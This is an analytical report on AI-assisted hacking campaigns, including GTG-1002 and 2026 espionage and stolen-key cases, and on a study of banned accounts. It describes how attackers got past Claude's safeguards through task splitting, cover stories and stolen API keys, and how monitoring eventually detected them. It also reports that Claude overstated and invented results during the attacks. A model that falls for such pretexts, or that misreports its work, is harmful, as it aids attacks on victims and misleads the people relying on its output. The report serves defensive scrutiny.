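The operators got past Claude's safety training by revealing little that was incriminating. Their behaviour over time was much harder to hide from monitoring, and Anthropic reports that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group was sending thousands of requests, often several per second. Legitimate software often does the same, so speed alone probably didn't expose the group.

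Graham told the House Homeland Security Committee that an automated system flagged the activity and that people then investigated. Anthropic's systems include classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which search for patterns typical of malicious code, but he did not say which system flagged it. If it was a classifier, it helped Anthropic detect the attack even though it had not blocked it.

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. When Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham said the attackers had used a private network to hide where their requests came from, split the attack into harmless-looking parts, and used deception. Anthropic then spent ten days finding and banning the accounts, so some of them may have kept working during the investigation. The group could therefore have had Claude's help for up to three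 and a half weeks, which is a long time when an attacker's agents can find and exploit a weakness in an afternoon.

The bans cut the group off from Claude but not from networks it had already entered. If the group had passed its access to other teams, they could have carried on without AI. Warning the victims may therefore have done more good than banning the accounts. Anthropic does not say how many of the failed attempts it interrupted, so it is hard to tell how much damage the monitoring prevented. The company has since improved its classifiers and was developing an early-warning system for autonomous attacks when it published the report.

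### False and exaggerated results

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all its results, which Graham said limited the operation's effectiveness.

Some of these mistakes would have caused the group more trouble than others. An invented password fails as soon as someone tries it, but it takes somebody who knows the subject to recognise that a document Claude presents as secret is public. The need for careful checking is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's examples, in which operators spent only five to twenty minutes reviewing several hours of work on a stolen database. Either the operators were not very careful or Anthropic chose examples that went smoothly.

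Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Nobody designed them as a safeguard, and they should become less common as models improve. In AISI's 2026 tests, models finished long simulated attacks without anyone checking their work, so the obstacle has probably shrunk already. It may last longer in espionage than in those tests, because a model can confirm that it has reached a particular database more easily than it can judge whether a document would interest an intelligence service.

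### The dispute over the evidence

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's report concerned what it left out. Investigators who expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or the digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces. Anthropic published none, so an organisation it had not notified could not check whether it was a victim. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this omission with the detailed indicators in a recent advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign counterparts.

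Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no intelligence that defenders could act on. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist who writes as djnn asks which tools the group used, what information it took and how defenders could recognise an AI agent in their networks. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) says the outlet asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

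Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it has agreements, but did not want to make them public. Graham later testified that other leading AI developers were among the partners. This only partly answers the complaint, because companies that did not receive the indicators still cannot search for them. The indicators may have been less useful than the critics assumed, because the group mostly used common tools, which Beaumont thought existing detection would probably catch. But details of the group's private network could still have helped. The use of AI also did not prevent publication in a similar case. The Stack points out that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had published indicators in a report on another group believed to be linked to China, which it judged to be using language models.

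Others thought Anthropic had an interest in exaggerating. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta had released open-weight models. Announcing that spies used its product to break into government agencies could also embarrass Anthropic, although it makes the product sound powerful. Anthropic did use the case politically. Graham cited it before Congress as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, a policy Anthropic supports.

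One of Anthropic's mistakes also exaggerated the attack. In its shorter post, the company first claimed thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error doesn't suggest that Anthropic made anything up, but it was large enough to be a good reason to want a second source.

The critics also doubted that AI had made much difference. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get such reliable work out of models that frustrated everyone else. This objection looks weak now, because some of the simulated attacks that models completed in AISI's tests were probably harder than anything Anthropic described. However, those were later models, and Anthropic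 does not say which version of Claude the group used, so the tests make its account more plausible but do not confirm it.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, made a better objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done just as well. Later tests of other models can't settle that, because it depends on what happened in this campaign.

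### What later sources add

The campaign now has an entry in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry breaks the attack down into more than two dozen standard techniques, a breakdown that djnn had found missing from Anthropic's report. But it cites the same single source for every technique, and its descriptions follow Anthropic's report so closely that the source is almost certainly Anthropic. MITRE's wording on attribution, "likely China nexus", is if anything more cautious than Anthropic's. The entry is a convenient summary for defenders, but it does not corroborate the report, because it offers no visible evidence from a victim or another investigator.

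Congress did not provide independent confirmation either. When the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic in November about testifying, it attributed the facts of the campaign to "Anthropic's November 2025 report". At the hearing, Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered attack by the Chinese government on the United States, although Graham's written statement describes the targets as systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who also testified, called it the attack "described by Anthropic". When another member asked what CISA and its parent department could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. His testimony carries some weight because lying to Congress is a crime, but it is still Anthropic's account.

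Anthropic's account is more credible on what the group asked Claude to do than on what the group obtained. Anthropic has records of the requests, and inventing a campaign against 30 organisations that it claims to have been contacting would be very risky. However, it saw the victims' networks largely through Claude's work, and Claude sometimes made up its results. The company says its investigation validated the handful of successful intrusions, but it does not explain how. A statement from one victim, or from one of the partners that received the indicators, would do more to settle the matter than further summaries.

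### Did the espionage depend on deceiving Claude?

Claude would almost certainly have refused a plain request to break into a government agency and steal its files. Anthropic's account implies this, although it does not describe any refusals or any attempt to repeat the requests without the disguise. Claude would have done some of the smaller tasks without a cover story, such as listing the programs running on a server. But to use Claude for the whole operation, the group had to circumvent the safeguards by hiding what the operation was.

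It is harder to say whether the group could have found equal help elsewhere. Based on the lag that AISI measured, the best open-weight model in September 2025 was about as good as a commercial model from the preceding winter. Anthropic says that the features the attack relied on did not exist a year earlier, or were much less developed. An open model could probably have done parts of the work, but less reliably. A rival commercial model might have been good enough, though the group would probably have had to deceive that one as well. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025, using a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The approach was therefore not unique to Claude, though the NYU framework might not have worked as well against GTG-1002's targets.

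The most obvious substitute for Claude was more people. If the work needed about ten hackers, a government that runs espionage groups could presumably have found them, and Graham testified that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. People could therefore probably have done the same work against any one target, at a higher price, but perhaps not against 30 at once. Graham also told the House Homeland Security Committee that the operators "had to use our systems". The evidence shows only that they chose to, and it is not obvious why a Chinese group would choose an American model. They had to deceive Claude to use it, but they may have been able to spy on these organisations without it.

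Nobody outside the group knows how many of the successful intrusions would have happened without Claude. Ars Technica asks whether the group would have had more success with traditional methods, given how few of its attempts worked. Traditional methods might have worked better on each target, but a low success rate matters less when an attempt takes an operator only a few minutes. Without Claude, the group would have had to shorten its list, and it would presumably have kept the targets it valued most. If the handful of victims were among those, Claude's help may have changed how many organisations the group attacked without changing which ones it got into. If the group would otherwise have skipped them, they were breached because of Claude's help. Anthropic could narrow this down without naming anyone by saying how the successful intrusions began and whether an ordinary scanner would have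 found the same weaknesses.

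## What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

GTG-1002 was one of many users Anthropic has banned for hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify. It is much better evidence of what attackers want from a model than of how they get it, because it does not report how many accounts used a jailbreak or a pretext.

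### What the accounts wanted

Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different points in an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. Together, the accounts used Claude for all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Guru and colleagues seem to have counted each technique once per account, rather than counting every request, to reach their total of 13,873 observed actions. That total averages 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 techniques per account. Under this method, someone who asked Claude for help with phishing once would count the same as someone who asked a thousand times.

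| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading the victim's defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security tools | 54.9% |
| Injecting code into legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (moving between machines in a network) | 6.5% |

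In ATT&CK, evading defences means hiding from the victim's security software, so the figure of 84.4% does not measure how many users got round Claude's safeguards.

Most of the account holders wanted help preparing an attack. Malware development appears in 560 of the 832 accounts, and lateral movement in only 54. Four tactics that come late in an attack (gaining higher privileges, lateral movement, stealing data and damaging systems) together make up 8.7% of all observations. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use models less once they are inside a network. Other possible explanations are that Claude refused such requests more often, or that few of these users ever got into a network.

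The study's "malware development" category is also broad. Its examples include custom scripts, automated account management and ways to defeat the fingerprinting that websites use to recognise a browser. The last two seem more typical of someone running fake accounts than of someone breaking into a company.

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so using an agent does not distinguish GTG-1002 from the rest.

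### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. A later version of the study by Guru and colleagues describes its three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence suggests about them, and what they do to evade detection.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and the API, through which other programs use Claude, get the most points for interface because they make automation easier.
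- Impact, worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Anthropic adds its three parts instead, because it wanted to rank accounts by how much attention they deserve, even when one part is missing or unknown. For example, a user with obvious criminal intent might get Claude to write working malware, but investigators know of no victim. If the account scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, adding gives 60 and multiplying gives 0. Anthropic would then ignore a user it wants to stop if it relied on the multiplied score. Guru and colleagues give another example, a novice with no harmful intent who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit.

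Because the score adds its parts together, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as the authors acknowledge. It also does not measure uplift, because none of its parts estimates what the user could have done without Claude.

### Why skill and breadth predict the score weakly

A hacker's skill and the number of techniques they used are only weakly correlated with their score. The correlation is 0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in scores that each accounts for, about 8% for skill and 7% for the number of techniques. Skill was removed from the score before the first figure was calculated, since otherwise skill would partly have been compared with itself. The six highest-scoring accounts stay in the same order when skill is removed.

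*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The paper's explanation for this small gap is that Claude can supply skill that the user lacks. However, the gap concerns what people used Claude for, and a novice may be much worse at making the results work on a real target.

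The weak correlations could also result from how the accounts were scored and selected. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and any errors in those grades would tend to weaken the correlation with skill. The way accounts are found could weaken it further. If Anthropic finds some accounts because the user is clearly an expert and others because the harm is clearly serious, skill and harm will be less closely related among banned accounts than among attackers in general. According to its published description, the score gives no points for the number of techniques, so a strong correlation with breadth would have been surprising.

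The kind of technique matters more. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring may have produced some of that difference, because lateral movement is among the activities with the highest risk weight. The authors checked for this kind of effect with skill but report no such check for lateral movement.

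Guru and colleagues use GTG-1002 as an example of risk that a count of techniques misses. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more. They attribute the group's score to its scaffolding, which let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another instead of just advising on each.

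The scaffolding is a good reason to worry about GTG-1002, but it doesn't obviously explain the group's score of 100. None of the published parts of the score gives points for scaffolding itself, although it may have raised the group's marks for what the model could enable. Claude Code can't explain the score either, because most of the other accounts also used it. The group also needed full marks for threat and impact, which a state-sponsored group with government victims would be likely to get whatever software it had built. Anthropic had presumably also investigated GTG-1002 more thoroughly than most accounts, so it had more evidence for awarding points.

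### The rise in medium-risk accounts

Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months of the study and 56% in the second six months. It takes the increase as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous.

The accounts' use of Claude changed much less than their ratings. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Looking for valid accounts inside a network rose 8.9% and automated removal of data rose 6.2%, while phishing fell 8.6% and developing tools such as malware fell 12%. These changes suggest more work inside networks, but they seem too small to explain such a large jump in ratings by themselves. Many accounts may score close to the cutoff between low and medium, so a small general increase would move many of them across it. The paper does not give the cutoff.

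Very few accounts seem to have been rated above medium risk. Anthropic shared most of the data with the American telecoms company Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera.pages.dev, 2026), a security practitioner's commentary, puts the share rated high or critical at less than 1% of 793 accounts, or at most seven. Even if the other 39 accounts were all high risk, the total would be only 46 of 832. Unless Anthropic changed its scoring in between, the increase was probably mostly a shift from low to medium.

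Better detection may have contributed to the rising share of risky accounts, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, and so may better models. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same request could earn more points with a stronger model. Guru and colleagues also say that more attackers are using AI, which may well be true, but the rising share doesn't establish it. They do not publish the total number of bans or how the 832 accounts divide between the two halves.

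### Verizon's calmer reading

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that users employed a median of 15 techniques, close to Anthropic's 16, and that some used as many as 40 or 50. Guru and colleagues explain that Verizon had 11 months of data, which Anthropic then extended to 12.

To see how unusual the techniques were, Verizon compared the AI-assisted work on malware and other tools with malware that researchers had already catalogued. The median technique had 55 known examples performing the same function, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded, in a passage that jcmunera.pages.dev quotes, that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the company warned its assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published.

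This sounds more reassuring than Anthropic's account, but the two are compatible. Familiar techniques can do more damage when more people can use them.

Even if the 55 existing programs in Verizon's comparison already do what an attacker wants, a refusal from Claude could still hinder the attacker. Security software is more likely to recognise a program that researchers have already catalogued, so a new version that no scanner recognises could be more useful than all 55. The users of nearly two thirds of the accounts wanted help disguising their files or code.

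Verizon's analysis relies on the same accounts as Anthropic's, so it is not an independent check. The breaches in the rest of its report don't provide one either, because they come from other contributors and only partly overlap in time with the accounts. They date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) page.

Since 2025, Google's reports on Gemini have described selected cases without giving totals for comparison. Other widely quoted figures count attacks rather than accounts. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* puts the share of malicious breaches involving AI at a quarter, and CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites an estimate by the security firm CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. Neither figure shows how often the attackers had to get past a safeguard.

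### What the accounts reveal about circumvention

Guru and colleagues give no count of jailbreaks, pretexts or refusals. Anthropic's summary says that the state-sponsored group "manipulated" Claude Code, but not how many of the others did anything similar. The threat part of the score includes efforts to evade detection, which might mean telling Claude a false story but might equally mean hiding an internet address. Guru and colleagues do not publish that part separately. ATT&CK is little help because it classifies what attackers do to their victims and has no natural category for lying to a chatbot.

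Anthropic has the conversations, so it could estimate, at least roughly, what share of the users lied to Claude. If its investigators checked a random 100 of the 832 accounts, the share they found would probably be within ten percentage points of the share for all 832.

The 560 accounts that used Claude to develop malware are not a reliable estimate of how many users circumvented its safeguards. Claude may have agreed to some plain requests, especially for scripts that looked ordinary. Verizon also describes the users as having "researched or used" AI assistance with techniques, which leaves open whether Claude always gave them what they wanted. Anthropic has since introduced safeguards on its most capable models that block requests for things like ransomware as they arrive, and it sends riskier dual-use work through a verification programme for defenders. Some users may therefore have faced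 fewer obstacles for at least part of the year than they would now.

Many of the account holders presumably got useful help, because someone whom Claude refused every time would be unlikely to keep asking until they had covered 16 techniques. It is unknown how many had to lie to get that help.

Even a full count would probably understate how common pretexts are because, as with Google's cases, a user with a convincing pretext may never attract attention. If Anthropic catches such a user, it may still find too little evidence in the account to classify it.

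The study also uses "account" and "actor" almost interchangeably, and it doesn't explain how it counted groups like GTG-1002, which used many accounts. If another group split its work between accounts and Anthropic failed to link them, the study would record several people with modest aims instead of one group with an ambitious one.

Anthropic plans to use the findings to improve its classifiers, which is sensible but will make later comparisons harder. If the new classifiers are better at recognising lateral movement, more of next year's banned accounts will involve it, even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change.

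In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or another provider to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the study probably understates what the most capable ones are doing.

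## Espionage operations disrupted in 2026 and stolen access to AI models

The 832 accounts show what attackers ask Claude for, but not how any one operation works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes in much more detail individual operations that misused Claude and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical. Two are espionage operations, which it labels GTG-20006 and GTG-10007. In three others, criminals and an activist used access to AI models that they had stolen from paying customers to run attacks.

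### GTG-20006: spying on Ukraine and its suppliers

GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats, and on companies that make military drones or parts for them. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations, so some of them may have appeared only in the plans. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says the campaign "hit" more than 20, which goes further than Anthropic's report. It is also unclear what Anthropic counted as a target, because it says the group scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

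The group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components, took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which let it attack guests' devices. Anthropic gives no total for successful break-ins, but the ones described here come to about a dozen, even if the drone companies are among the eight organisations that had mail stolen. GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets.

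Claude helped at every stage. It researched targets, built and ran the phishing platform, ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials, moved between machines and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group's agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, kept changing it until they didn't. Defenders have usually been able to slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to make new ones. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders, but it qualifies the claim with "at least in theory" and does not say how often the rebuilt malware got past a real victim's defences.

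Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy, with Claude carrying out operations and a person choosing each target. Some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files without human involvement. In the phishing work, the operators intervened mostly to adjust the stored instructions that Claude Code was following. GTG-1002's operators also approved each attack and decided what to steal, but Anthropic does not say whether GTG-20006's operators did.

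### How firmly GTG-20006 is linked to the Russian state

Anthropic calls its attribution of this operation "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", Microsoft's name for a Russian state-sponsored group, but does not say outright that the Russian government ran it. It says one operator was a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, and it later calls the group "state-nexus". It gives no level of confidence, though it attributed GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) uses the same cautious wording and says the Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond.

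Anthropic connects the Claude accounts to the hotel Wi-Fi campaign. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published on 31 July, attributes that campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, but their statements predate this campaign and concern the group in general.

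The security firm ReliaQuest, which had reported on part of the hotel campaign a week earlier, thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. According to iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* (2026), Microsoft acknowledged some overlap with an APT28 operation but kept its own attribution. The companies disagree about which Russian agency was responsible, which does little to weaken the case that a state was behind the campaign. ReliaQuest also saw traffic from travellers in finance, law, health care and retail, while Anthropic says the group was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Both could be right if the group collected data from everyone on the network and sorted it afterwards.

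Anthropic's and Microsoft's reports are not fully independent, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for supporting its investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*. But Microsoft did its own analysis of the malware, found code comments that suggested AI had helped to write it, and concluded that the group had used AI for a significant part of the operation. One name on Anthropic's list of the group's malware also closely matches the name that the malware Microsoft studied uses when it installs itself. This is stronger corroboration than any published for GTG-1002.

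### GTG-10007: students, exploits and about fifty targets

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, Hunan. Two of them were undergraduates at a school of computing in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic names no agency, sponsor or client, and gives no level of confidence that the group worked for a government. It does give confidence levels for several Chinese surveillance operations in the same report, so it probably lacked the evidence to say more about GTG-10007.

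There are some signs of a link to the state. The group surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and its software collected public material on military doctrine and regional defence, which Anthropic thinks matches the priorities of state intelligence. But the operators' manual work focused only on victims inside China. A Chinese intelligence service has no obvious reason to want a Chinese retailer broken into, but students might do it for practice or for money. The operators could also have been contractors with a sideline. The published evidence only supports describing them as Chinese-speaking.

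The group targeted about fifty organisations, and Anthropic describes three successes. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, reached a retailer's live systems, and obtained citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The government agency theft is hard to reconcile with the statement that hands-on work was only domestic, unless the group's automated software retrieved the records.

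GTG-10007 also used Claude to look for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Claude examined the software of network and security devices, wrote code to exploit possible flaws, and tested the code on copies in the group's own lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These findings may be unreliable, since Claude often exaggerated its results for GTG-1002. But in separate research on a major security product, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its lab. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit devices belonging to government organisations, but does not say whether any attempt worked or used one of the new flaws.

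The operators built the workflows, read the output, and took part in the break-ins, but much of the other work ran without them. A lead agent divided reconnaissance among many others, and thirteen agents gathered public documents on a schedule. The reconnaissance software also used the results of each sweep to add targets for the next. Anthropic says that, in general, people are still heavily involved in choosing targets, but in this operation the operators seem to have chosen the kinds of target and let the software pick some of the specific ones.

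### What is missing on refusals

Anthropic does not mention a refusal, a pretext or a jailbreak in its account of either espionage operation. Claude's safeguards may have posed little obstacle to GTG-10007's search for flaws in lab copies of commercial products, because security researchers do the same work. Someone who had worked at a security company could have described it as a researcher would, without lying much. This explanation does not extend to breaking into a retailer, and Anthropic does not say how the group presented that work to Claude.

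The omission is stranger for GTG-20006, because a model should refuse a plain request to rewrite malware until security software stops recognising it. The group may have disguised its purpose or split the task, or Claude may have complied with a plain request. Task splitting seems the most likely explanation, because the group already divided its work into automated workflows and GTG-1002 had succeeded that way, but this is a guess.

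Anthropic does discuss refusals in other cases, including that of GTG-30006, an Iranian user who built phishing pages and spying tools for use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's direct, plainly malicious requests. Few refusal rates from real misuse are available, and Anthropic does not say whether this one is based on ten requests or many more. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over several sessions, and the user still got a working toolkit.

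Two surveillance cases suggest that the form of a request affects whether Claude refuses it as much as its purpose does. Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to Chinese security organs, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be brought under "control". In the other case, which involved two Iranian security units, it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic admits that many requests for surveillance software got through, and code rarely shows whom its user intends to watch.

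Anthropic reports refusals in these cases, so it presumably also knows whether Claude refused any requests from the two espionage groups. Even one sentence about this would help show how much the groups relied on circumventing safeguards.

### How stolen access gets round safeguards

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer to the developer. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer. Businesses often expose keys by accident in public code, phone apps or websites, and thieves constantly search for them. Anthropic describes a trade in which brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted Claude access, secretly sent customers' requests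 to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

A stolen key lets an attacker avoid the safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is. The real customer has already passed any identity checks, and the customer's location hides that of an attacker in a country where the developer does not offer its models. Claude and its classifiers still receive the same request whoever owns the key, so they should refuse it about as often. The main exception is a key that comes with looser safeguards or access to a restricted model, such as one stolen from a vetted defender. Anthropic says that some groups have tried to get restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

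Theft also makes bans less effective. If the developer closes the account, it cuts off an innocent customer and the attacker moves on to another key. But the owner may notice an unexpected bill and cancel the key. The developer can also compare the account's traffic with the customer's normal use. A retailer's account that suddenly starts scanning other companies' networks should look odd, unless the attacker keeps the volume low or spreads it over many keys.

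### Three groups that used stolen keys

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them to blend the requests in with the owners' own. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the attack worked on at least four sites. The activist also stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine to look up people connected with the targeted movement. Anthropic does not say whether Claude refused any of the activist's requests.

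GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. During one series of break-ins, they stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, continued attacking a non-profit organisation, and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of that work.

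Stolen keys did not obviously keep these two operations hidden for longer than accounts of their own would have. GTG-1002 had Claude's help for about as long, up to three and a half weeks. However, Anthropic can give durations only for operations it has found, and a thief who used a stolen key more sparingly might still be using it.

The affiliates did not need stolen keys to reach a model either, because they were already using other access for their attacks when they switched. The theft saved them money and helped conceal them. The activist might also have been able to open an ordinary account. Users in Russia and China have a stronger need for stolen keys or some other workaround, because Anthropic does not allow access from either country. Anthropic does not say how GTG-20006 or GTG-10007 got access.

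GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies, and had hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one set of stolen data. It then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its credentials, including keys for models from several developers. The group switched to those keys for its attacks and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says they all failed.

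That failure supports limiting access. Very few people outside Anthropic would have had a key that worked for an unreleased model, so thieves would have had few people to steal one from. When a developer shares a model with many partners, thieves have more places to steal access from, and some partners will protect their keys less well than the developer does.

### No malicious hacking found on Fable or Mythos

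All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable, its most capable model open to the public, or on the Mythos models, which are available only to selected users. In the same sentence, it says that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, which invites readers to conclude that the safeguards are why it found none.

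Safeguards may be part of the explanation. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model, explicitly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is direct evidence, independent of pre-release tests, that Fable's safeguards deterred at least one determined user. But Zhipu continued its project with the other models. For Mythos, restricted access is a simpler explanation than refusals, since most attackers could not send it requests at all.

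The older models may also have been good enough. GTG-20006 used them to steal mail from at least eight organisations, and one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An attacker with working software built around Opus has little reason to move to a model that refuses more. GTG-50020's search for an unreleased model is evidence against this explanation, unless the group only wanted to sell the access. Attackers also had limited time to try Fable 5, because Anthropic launched it partway through the period the report covers.

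Anthropic may have missed some cases too. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that when attackers use several companies' models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them. A user skilled enough to get past Fable's safeguards would probably also be better than average at avoiding detection. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its newest models appearing free of misuse. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company was planning to offer shares to the public that autumn.

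The older models would be enough to explain these cases on their own, though Zhipu's retreat suggests that Fable's safeguards also helped. Anthropic could say whether any of the groups it banned had tried Fable first, although that wouldn't show how many cases it had missed. If several groups had tried Fable and given up, that would be good evidence that the safeguards worked, but if none had tried, the older models were probably sufficient.

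### Have criminals caught up with states?

Anthropic claims that AI gives criminals and activists capabilities that only states used to have, and that the main difference between the three is "no longer sophistication but intent". It compares GTG-20006 with the activist and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, all of whom attacked many victims using AI agents to do work that would once have required a team.

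Yet the same report says that the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely novel technique. Both statements can be true if the criminals gained labour. A state could always pay for more hackers, and a lone activist can now get some of the same work from a model. That is a large change for victims, but it doesn't give criminals a state's other advantages, such as secret techniques, informants or the patience to stay hidden for years. One suspected affiliate carelessly exposed his own server addresses and passwords. ShinyHunters was also stealing data on a large scale before these cases, so AI doesn't fully explain its reach.

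The report's best evidence for Anthropic's claim is that students found unknown flaws in a major security product and one activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in widely used software. Such work used to require specialists. Finding or exploiting a new flaw does not always require a new technique, so these cases are consistent with Anthropic's remark about familiar methods, but they make it less reassuring.

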